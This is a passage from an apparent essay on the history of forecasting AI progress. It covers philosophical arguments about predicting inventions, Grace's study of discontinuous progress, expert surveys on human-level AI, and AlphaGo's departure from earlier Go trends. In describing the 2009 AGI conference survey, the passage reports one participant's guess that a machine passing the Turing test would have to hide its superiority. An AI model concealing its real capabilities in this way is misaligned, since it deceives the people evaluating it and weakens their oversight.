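Some philosophers have argued that forecasting inventions is impossible in principle. Karl Popper claimed in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can anticipate today what people will discover only tomorrow, since anyone who could would already have made the discovery. Alasdair MacIntyre developed the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example. Suppose someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The predictor has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and so invents the wheel by explaining the prediction.

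The argument holds for a new method described in enough detail to build, but it doesn't rule out predicting a capability. The same Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that people would find a way to move heavy loads without carrying them, and he might have given a date if loads had been getting steadily heavier. Kurzweil predicted a computer chess champion by 1998 without knowing how Deep Blue would work.

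The argument also gives little reason to think AlexNet was unpredictable, because the "wheel", the convolutional network, already existed. LeCun had been training such networks since the late 1980s, though it was still uncertain whether larger ones would beat other methods. Only some parts, such as dropout, were new. A forecaster in 1998 could not have named dropout, but she could reasonably have expected researchers to find some remedy for memorisation, just as someone who extrapolates the speed of chips expects engineers to solve manufacturing problems that nobody has met yet.

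### Rutherford, Fermi and the Wrights

A more practical argument is that even the best-placed experts usually fail to see a breakthrough coming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), citing well-known failures of foresight. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised the first one. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine".

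Yudkowsky thinks such errors are natural because experts judge how far off a breakthrough is by whether they can see how to achieve it. When they can't, a breakthrough two years away feels as distant as one fifty years away. Progress also depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasters have only average knowledge of the field. He concludes that people can rarely predict the timing of a breakthrough with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

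He once tested this on a conference panel of leading AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident could not happen within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot would not put away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that no program would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%. A paper soon reported about 70%, which was still below the predicted limit but much closer to it.

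The revival of deep learning fits Yudkowsky's argument fairly well. LeCun was among the best-informed people on neural networks, yet 22 months before AlexNet he told a workshop that progress on images needed more structured models. The relevant knowledge was also scattered. Li knew her dataset but thought neural networks were outdated, and Huang was selling chips to physicists.

Hindsight makes the clues easier to see, as Yudkowsky warns. Someone following the field in 2010 would have seen no sign that Cireşan's records mattered more than the network that recognised only 26% of Caltech-101 images, the poor reception of ImageNet or the falling downloads of CUDA.

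Michael Aird objects in *Failures in technology forecasting* to how Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord use the historical cases, which are less clear than they seem. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" but, when asked what he meant, said 10%, which may not have been a bad forecast. Wright's remark is known only from his own 1908 account, and he apparently made it in private. Rutherford's dismissal helped prompt the physicist Leo Szilard to think of the chain reaction, so the forecast contributed to its own failure.

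Rutherford may also have been largely right. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, explains that he was discussing nuclear reactions set off by the proton beam of a new particle accelerator, which is a hopeless way to produce power. A report in the Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), said that experiments had "proved to be moonshine" the hopes of releasing energy by splitting atoms, without saying that this applied only to the accelerator method. Yudkowsky describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from fission, which was not discovered until 1938. Rutherford judged the known method correctly. If he also meant to rule out atomic energy in general, he was treating the failure of one method as a limit on what any method could do, as Dreyfus did with computers.

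Aird's most important objection is to how people select such cases. Anyone who searches the history of technology for embarrassing forecasts will find a few, whether experts are wrong 1% or 99% of the time. Someone looking for the opposite lesson could start with Simon's predictions of 1957 and 1960 and conclude that experts expect breakthroughs far too soon.

His readers disagreed about how much this matters. One replied that Fermi lacked most of the information he needed in 1939, whether he said 10% or 0.001%, and that this is what makes technology hard to forecast. Another, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, suggested that nuclear weapons and aeroplanes might both be among the hundred most important inventions. If they are, and both took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of those inventions did, even if someone picked these two examples selectively.

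### How often technologies jump ahead of trend

Kokotajlo also proposed a less biased sample, an AI Impacts study he had worked on that measured sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the findings. For each new record, such as the longest bridge or the fastest Atlantic crossing, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve. They then calculated how many years ahead of that trend the record was, at the previous rate of progress, as in the AlexNet table. They counted a lead of at least ten years as a discontinuity, and called it "robust" if Grace judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

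| Type of jump | Events found |
|---|---|
| Robust, more than 100 years ahead of trend | 10 |
| Robust, 10 to 100 years ahead | 5 |
| At least 10 years ahead, but on an unclear trend | 48 |

Nuclear weapons were one of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Of the trends in the study, 32% contained at least one of these very large jumps, but an average trend had only about one per thousand years.

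Even that rate may be too high for technology in general, since the researchers chose many of the trends because they suspected jumps in them. The results also depend on the assumed curve. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in ship size. Its lead falls to 11 or 13 years if the trend is instead a curve that kept steepening, as the data suggest.

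AlexNet does not count as a discontinuity by this standard, since it was at most six years ahead of the trend. Progress in computer chess was even smoother. Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a substantial jump, but two trends are too few to tell us much about AI.

A jump ahead of trend need not be a surprise. The intercontinental missile, first tested successfully in August 1957, cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace argues that someone could have foreseen this. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, so anyone watching both could have predicted that the delivery time would fall sharply once a rocket had the range.

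AlexNet, by contrast, was a small jump that shocked vision researchers. They had been following the scores of their own methods while neural networks got better at recognising digits, speech and traffic signs. An observer who followed the networks might have expected them to overtake the other methods once they could handle full-sized photographs, much as rockets overtook aeroplanes. But while engineers could use physics to calculate the speed a missile needed, nobody knew how many images or parameters a network needed.

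Grace's study suggests that the rate of progress may change after a breakthrough. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. ImageNet followed the same pattern. Among entries trained only on the contest's own images, the best error rate fell by less than a tenth between 2010 and 2011, but by more than a quarter in the year after AlexNet. In late 2012, the sensible forecast was that progress would stay fast.

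### Models trained only on old text

Hindsight is hard to remove from all these arguments because everyone who makes them knows what happened. Researchers have recently begun to build language models that lack this information by training them only on text from before a chosen date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that simply telling a modern model to ignore what it learned about later events does not work reliably.

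Talkie, one of the largest of these historical models, has 13 billion parameters and learned from English books, newspapers, patents and other documents published up to about 1930. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's makers hope to find out whether such a model can anticipate later discoveries. They cite a challenge from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

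The early results are modest. In Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Talkie's makers report that the model gave a lower probability to descriptions of events after its cutoff, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s. This confirms that the model knows less about later decades, but it doesn't test foresight. To test foresight, researchers would have to check whether the model gives real later events a higher probability than invented ones that would have seemed equally plausible in 1930.

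The writer Robin Sloan tested Talkie on something closer to a discovery. He asked whether electric circuits might somehow correspond to George Boole's logic, and the reply was "I think not." Shannon established that correspondence in the late 1930s, and digital computers depend on it. Sloan considers the test unfair because nobody had trained Talkie to reason at length. But the question also made the test easier, because it contained most of the idea. MacIntyre's difficulty applies here too, since an examiner who knows the discovery can easily give it away in the question.

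Another danger is that later knowledge can leak into a model's training data. Talkie's makers avoided using modern AI systems to read scanned pages because these can insert present-day facts into old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for leaks that uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model correctly recalls an event from after its cutoff, its training data probably includes later text.

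To test whether the revival of deep learning could have been predicted, researchers would need a model trained on the scientific literature up to 2011 and nothing later. *SciTBERT* (2026) comes close. It provides a separate model for each year, trained only on the papers, patents and web pages available by then. But these models fill in missing words instead of answering questions, and the series starts in 2013, which is two years too late for this test.

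## 2009–2016: expert polls, studies of past predictions, and the game of Go

Muehlhauser knows of no expert poll on human-level AI between the 1972 survey and one in 2005. Several more followed within a few years, and researchers also began to study old predictions as data. Most of the polls pointed to the middle of the 21st century, but the date could differ by decades depending on who was asked.

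In 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that launched AI. The organisers asked the audience when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never".

### The 2009 AGI conference

Three years later, participants at a small Washington conference for people working on AGI gave much earlier dates. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 of them, most of them AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median dates for a machine passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. When some participants asked which version of the test was meant, the organisers told them to think of an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might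 get through five minutes with tricks.

The participants also dated other milestones, and they disagreed about the order. The 50% date was 2030 for solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. One participant expected machines to do Nobel-quality science before they passed the Turing test, because to pass they would still have to learn to hide their superiority. Another thought that advances in language processing might let a machine pass third-grade exams without being as intelligent as a child.

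Most participants thought $100 billion a year in funding would make little difference. Many believed that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, and some expected that much money to slow the work. Goertzel and colleagues considered these answers sincere, since the respondents would have been the first to benefit from the funding. People who think progress depends on new ideas have no trend to extrapolate, so the participants' dates were largely intuition. The participants were also probably optimistic, since pessimists about AGI rarely attend a conference on building it.

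### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a larger poll with more varied respondents. They invited about 550 people between November 2012 and mid-2013, and 170 responded. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI exists, defining it as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human. The overall medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

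The table compares their four groups with the three that the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed in early 2017, using the same definition.

| Group | Responses | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013* | | | |
| Participants at two AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 2093 |
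| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 2070 |
| *Walsh, 2017* | | | |
| Authors at AI conferences | 200 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics specialists | 101 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of a news article about AI | 548 | 2039 | 2060 |

People often quote Müller and Bostrom's result as "2040 to 2050". The 2040 date is the median of all responses. It matches the AGI group's median because that group supplied 42% of the responses. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The mean was 2081, later than the median because respondents could name any year up to 5000. These figures leave out everyone who ticked "never", as 16.5% did for the 90% date. Counting those answers as very distant dates would have moved the 90% median beyond 2075.

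Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while neural networks got 40% and large datasets 36%, although the poll began the month after AlexNet's results appeared. Three years earlier, the AGI-09 participants had shown little enthusiasm for any single technique, and probability theory had the most supporters. Neither poll ranked neural networks first, though they would dominate the next decade.

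### How the choice of respondents moves the date

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh pointed out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's responses came from leading AI researchers. The AGI participants were the largest group and had the highest response rate, at 65% compared with 29% for the most cited authors. Walsh suspected that AI researchers who were not working on AGI would give later dates. In his own survey, AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's overall figure.

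The AGI participants can explain only part of that gap. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey said 2050, still 11 years earlier than Walsh's figure. Perhaps the few eminent researchers who replied were unusually optimistic. Also, unlike Müller and Bostrom, Walsh asked his respondents to judge whether 70 occupations were at risk of automation before he asked about HLMI. Thinking about that many jobs could well make "most human professions" seem a harder standard.

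The comparison between Walsh's own groups is more direct, since they all answered the same questions. The news readers gave a 50% date more than twenty years earlier than the specialists did. But they had reached the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten leading poker players, so they were not a representative sample of the public. The specialists' 90% dates, 2109 and 2118, mean little more than "after 2100", because the last year Walsh offered was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never".

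*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey in which people at two mainstream AI conferences and one devoted to human-level AI answered the same questionnaire. The conference a respondent attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast, and those at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates with less uncertainty.

The same effect makes it hard to compare polls over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* counts 19 surveys and notes that their combined dates mostly fell between 2035 and 2050, but moved to between 2040 and 2070 after 2016. The later surveys relied much more on mainstream machine-learning researchers, so the dates could have moved later during years of rapid progress even if nobody had become more pessimistic.

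### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala studied predictions that people had chosen to publish, rather than answers to polls. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a timeline for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% probability, or the median expert's answer if the prediction came from a survey. Some predictions were for machines slightly below or well above human level, and he left their dates unchanged because there were about as many of one as of the other.

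"Within forty years" could be read as a deadline forty years away or as a range whose midpoint is twenty. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later reworking of the collection, objects that the midpoint method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. Taking midpoints could also have created part of the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found.

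Armstrong and Sotala found that the predictions disagreed widely, often by fifty years. The predictions also clustered, with 34 of the 95 placing AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. The share was 34% among the predictions they labelled as expert and 39% among the rest. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts on AI had no special ability to predict when it would arrive.

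Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect this. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone predicting human-level AI gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which is progress that takes a lot of work and money, from "insight", which needs new ideas. People can estimate grind fairly well, and even video games, which take a lot of creative work, usually come out within a reasonable time of the announced date. But mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, which takes insight. Forecasters who rely on computing power treat AI as grind, often without showing that no further insight is needed.

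### Do people predict AI within their own lifetime?

Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, proposed in 2007 that people tend to predict a life-saving technology for about the time they expect to die. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after two people whose observations had suggested it. Armstrong and Sotala were able to estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Of these, 12 (22%) predicted that AI would arrive within five years, before or after, of the forecaster's expected death. About nine would have done so if the predicted dates had been spread evenly across the sixty years around the expected deaths.

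AI Impacts tested the idea differently, by comparing forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone forecast AI for the end of their own life, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten. The correlation between age and waiting time was −0.017, practically zero. Some forecasters may still have hoped to be rescued, but the collection shows no sign of a general tendency.

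### The spreadsheet error

The claim that experts and non-experts made the same predictions rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Its "expert authority" column was one of eight that described how the forecaster had arrived at the prediction. That column covered experts who relied on intuition and journalists who relied on experts, but not experts who gave an argument.

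Armstrong and Sotala reported comparing 62 expert predictions with 33 others, and exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority". Both men accepted the correction. Five people, including Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good, appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. These five accounted for only a little over a tenth of the data, but other people were misclassified too. The comparison treated Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a non-expert.

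Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's field.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although they are small. AI Impacts' version of the collection has only 13 AGI researchers, so 54% is about seven people. The cluster is still there overall, but it comes mostly from AGI researchers and futurists. Other AI researchers were almost as likely to predict more than 75 years as 10 to 25 years. The error did not affect the finding that forecasters disagreed widely, or the test of the lifetime theory.

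Walsh's readers expected AI sooner than the specialists did, while the "others" here expected it much later. "Non-expert" covers too many kinds of people for us to infer from either result how the public's forecasts compare with researchers'.

A more basic problem is that the collection was never a fair sample. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and some unsuitable entries, added a few predictions, and ended up with 65. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from the circle of 1990s futurists, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (He counts 29 others, which should be 19 if the total is right.) Kruel published most of his interviews on a website created by the same institute that paid for the collection. People searching from another community, such as machine learning, might have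 found quite different forecasts.

People who volunteer a prediction also tend to have something exciting to announce. AI Impacts compared public statements with polls of similar people and found that about half of the polls gave later dates, with a typical difference of around a decade.

### The moving horizon and "Platt's law"

A cluster of predictions about twenty years ahead fits the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is a version of the joke that makes it thirty. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, used it against Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which pointed to about 2052. *Bio Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives other examples. Moravec in 1988 said 2010 and Kurzweil in 2001 said 2023, both 22 years ahead. Vinge in 1993 said 2023, thirty years ahead, but he knew about Platt's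 law and may have been joking.

Examples like these are easy to find because many forecasters gave more than one date. Moravec's 2010 date was for a supercomputer. His 1988 forecast for a personal computer was 2030, 42 years ahead. Kurzweil is a counterexample, since he has kept 2029 as his date for the Turing test since 1999, and his horizon has shrunk from thirty years to three.

The collected predictions offer only weak support. In AI Impacts' version, the year of a prediction has a correlation of 0.13 with the expected wait, so later forecasters expected to wait about as long as earlier ones. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for the expected wait to change. The six earliest predictions all gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so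 by luck only one time in 64.

More recent forecasts fit the idea badly. Sarma and colleagues report that over the past five years surveys, forecasting markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates instead of later ones.

Even a horizon that did move would not prove that forecasters were biased. Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI depends on an unpredictable insight with a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of its arriving within twenty years is then

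$$1 - (1 - 0.034)^{20} \approx 50\%$$

A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year should say "twenty years" today and, if it hasn't arrived and her estimate is unchanged, say it again next year. But she should lower the estimate after decades without success, because each year of failure is some evidence that the true figure is lower. In 2015, AI Impacts found weak evidence that people tend to predict AI in about twenty years, and little evidence that a bias caused this. Later data have not strengthened that evidence. A forecast of twenty or thirty years may deserve suspicion if its author gives no reasons, but the number itself is not evidence that the forecast is wrong.

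### Forecasts about Go

While these debates continued, a narrower question about the board game Go got a clear answer. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, so looking two moves ahead means considering about 62,500 sequences. It is also hard to write a rule for scoring an unfinished position. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on others all over the board.

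After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In the same year, the programmer Darren Cook bet another programmer, John Tromp, $1,000 that a program would beat Tromp, a good amateur player, by the end of 2010. Tromp won the match 4–0, but he lost a rematch 3–1 to a program named Zen in January 2012, about a year after the deadline.

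By then programs were improving quickly. Rémi Coulom, a French programmer, had helped develop Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. A program using it plays the game out from the current position thousands of times with partly random moves, counts how often each possible next move leads to a win, and spends more time on the moves that do well. It therefore needs no handwritten rule for scoring a position.

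Go players measure differences in strength by letting the weaker side place extra stones at the start. In August 2008 the program MoGo beat a professional with nine extra stones. Zen did so with four in March 2012, as did Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, in March 2014. Programs had gained five stones in about five and a half years, and at that rate they would have needed no extra stones by late 2018. But this trend is rough because it rests on single games against different professionals, and the programs gained nothing between 2012 and 2014.

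Experts disagreed about how long it would take a machine to match the world's best Go players. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that it could happen within ten years. Coulom told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take ten more years, but added that he did not like making predictions. Bostrom extrapolated the recent trend in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and also estimated about a decade.

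### What AlphaGo combined

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in Seoul. Hsu's deadline was the closest, but he had expected the winner to search by brute force, as Deep Blue did. AlphaGo instead examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

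AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search guided by two deep convolutional networks. The policy network suggested promising moves. DeepMind's researchers trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and it learned to guess the player's next move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy by making it play against earlier versions of itself. The value network learned from positions in these practice games to estimate which side would win, giving AlphaGo a scoring rule that nobody had been able to write by hand.

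None of these ideas was new on its own. Samuel's checkers program had learned by playing itself in the 1950s, and the networks were descendants of AlexNet. In December 2014, a team including AlexNet's co-author Ilya Sutskever had already reported that a convolutional network could play Go without searching ahead. It beat a traditional program in 97% of games and roughly matched a strong one that used Monte Carlo tree search. Readers of that paper had good reason to think that adding search to the network would produce a much stronger player, and that Coulom's estimate of ten years, made seven months earlier, was now too long.

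### Trend, hardware or effort?

AlphaGo was far ahead of other Go programs. The October 2015 version, running on a single computer, gave Crazy Stone four extra stones and still won 77% of their games. Go programs had been improving by just under one stone a year, so a lead of more than four stones amounted to over four years of progress.

In a February 2016 blog post, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that the leap looked much smaller after accounting for DeepMind's hardware and the size of its team. Part of his argument can be checked using DeepMind's ratings, on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

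| Program | Graphics chips used while playing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | None | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | None (Google's own AI chips) | 3,739 |

Going from 8 graphics chips to 176 added 250 points to AlphaGo's rating. With only two, it was already about 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone, so extra hardware during the game explains a fairly small part of its lead. Hardware mattered more before the game, when DeepMind trained the first policy network on 50 graphics chips for about three weeks. Effort also mattered, since Coulom wrote Crazy Stone largely alone, whereas DeepMind's paper in *Nature* had twenty authors.

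AlphaGo therefore departed from the trend in Go programs, mainly because it used neural networks, which had already transformed image recognition. More money and people also brought the date forward, but they would probably have achieved much less with the older kind of search. As with AlexNet, people who followed neural networks had more warning than people who followed only the scores of existing programs.

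After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Lee studied the games, judged that the program was not yet at his level, and predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. In the five months between the two matches, DeepMind raised AlphaGo's rating by about 600 points.

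## 2016–2026: the AI Impacts surveys and their graded milestones

In May and June 2016, about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked several hundred machine-learning researchers when they expected AI to reach human level and to manage 32 narrower tasks. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times with nearly the same questions. Many of the dates the 2016 respondents gave for the narrower tasks have now passed, so those forecasts can be checked against what happened.

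### Who answered

| Survey | Where the invited researchers had published | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | The same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | The same six | 1,580 | 10% |

AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed the people it had invited by mistake.

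A low response rate distorts the results if people with unusual views are more likely to reply. In 2016 the researchers tried to prevent this by leaving the topic out of the invitation and offering payment. They also looked up a sample of people who had not replied, to compare them with those who had. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls the differences small, though those who replied had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). These differences probably had little effect on the forecasts, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI. In the later surveys, Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Nobody can check whether the people who did not reply held different views about the future.

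Where respondents had studied made a much bigger difference. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. The headline figure of 45 years therefore depended on how many from each group replied. By 2023 the gap had shrunk, and respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

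The panels also consist mostly of different people. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had answered in 2016. The 2023 survey drew on four more conferences and journals, although Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The leading AI companies now publish less than they used to, and AI Impacts thinks their researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, so it may be missing the people who know most about the newest systems.

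### The dates for human-level AI

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead | 50% date for full automation of labour | Gap between the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some accounts give the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, the figure AI Impacts first published. Small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved the date by a year.

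The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey and another 5 years earlier in the survey 14 months later. Two moves in the same direction are only weak evidence that researchers' forecasts still lagged behind events.

In late 2019, Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, and her colleagues ran a separate survey of some of its respondents, along with new ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 50% date of 2060, almost the same as AI Impacts found in 2016 and 2022. But Zhang's definition of HLMI was easier to satisfy, since it did not require machines to do every task. It should have produced an earlier date if respondents had paid close attention to the definitions.

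### Combining the answers into one curve

AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to see how much these steps affect the result.

AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. This distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot match all three answers. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that matched every answer exactly, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

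The averaging matters much more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of some event by 2050 at 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 100%. The mean is 33%, but the median is only 5%. Many of the answers about full automation were split in this way, with one large group of respondents giving probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and another giving probabilities near 100%. The average of such answers rises very slowly, reaching 20% in 2051, 50% in the 2110s and 80% only in 2843. When a curve is this flat, a small change in the size of either group can move the 50% date by decades. This may be why the date for full automation jumped from 2138 to 2164 in 2022, while the date for HLMI barely moved.

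Adamczewski preferred medians. He also pooled the HLMI and full-automation answers with equal weight, because he considered them two versions of one question. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He said he chose the median largely for convenience and had very little confidence that it was better than the mean. He was much more confident that any summary should show how far respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. AI Impacts endorsed the work in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, saying that the work introduces several improvements.

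Pooling the two questions hides a disagreement that nobody has explained, but publishing them separately lets other papers report one date and omit the other. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for human-level performance. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, 2047, and one also gave the date for full automation, 2116, so most readers see only the earlier date.

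### Asking for a year or for a probability

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, people who named a year expected HLMI sooner than people who gave a probability. The 2023 answers, before any curve-fitting, show how large the difference is.

| Question about HLMI in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| In how many years will there be a 10% chance? | 5 years |
| In how many years will there be a 50% chance? | 20 years |
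| What is the chance within 10 years? | 10% |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% |
| What is the chance within 40 years? | 50% |

Respondents put each probability twice as far in the future when the question gives a year and asks for the probability as when it gives a probability and asks for the year. AI Impacts assigned the two wordings at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to be the cause.

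Each wording may encourage a different habit, though this is only a guess. People asked for the probability of an event that has never happened may start near zero and work upwards, while people asked for a year may start from the present and stop at the first year that sounds reasonable.

The effect also appears in questions about ordinary tasks. In 2016, respondents who named a year gave AI an even chance of composing a top-forty song within 10 years, while those who gave a probability for that period put it at 27.5%. But of ten tasks that Levermore (2023) checked, the probability wording produced a later forecast for only five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

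The gap between HLMI and full automation may be another framing effect. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and suggest several possible causes. Before answering about full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Working through hard examples may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have thought more about physical work when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks, or assumed that full automation required employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but respondents would have to be very pessimistic about the next century for that to explain a gap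 of 69 years.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article about the 2016 and 2022 surveys, Alexander offers a simpler explanation: most respondents had no settled opinion. Many worked on problems such as computer vision or robot arms and might never have thought about the date of human-level AI before the survey. They made up an answer on the spot, so the wording strongly influenced what they said.

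### Levermore's grading of the 2016 milestones

The 32 tasks ranged from winning at the video game Angry Birds to proving publishable theorems. In February 2023 Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 of them. He estimated from the panel's forecasts that the panel had expected about 9.

He used only the answers from people who had named years, because the others had been asked about dates that had not yet arrived. A task counted as feasible up to a year before a laboratory did it, so a task first achieved in February 2023 was already feasible in early 2022. He therefore looked up the probability the panel had given that each task would be feasible within 5.5 years of the survey.

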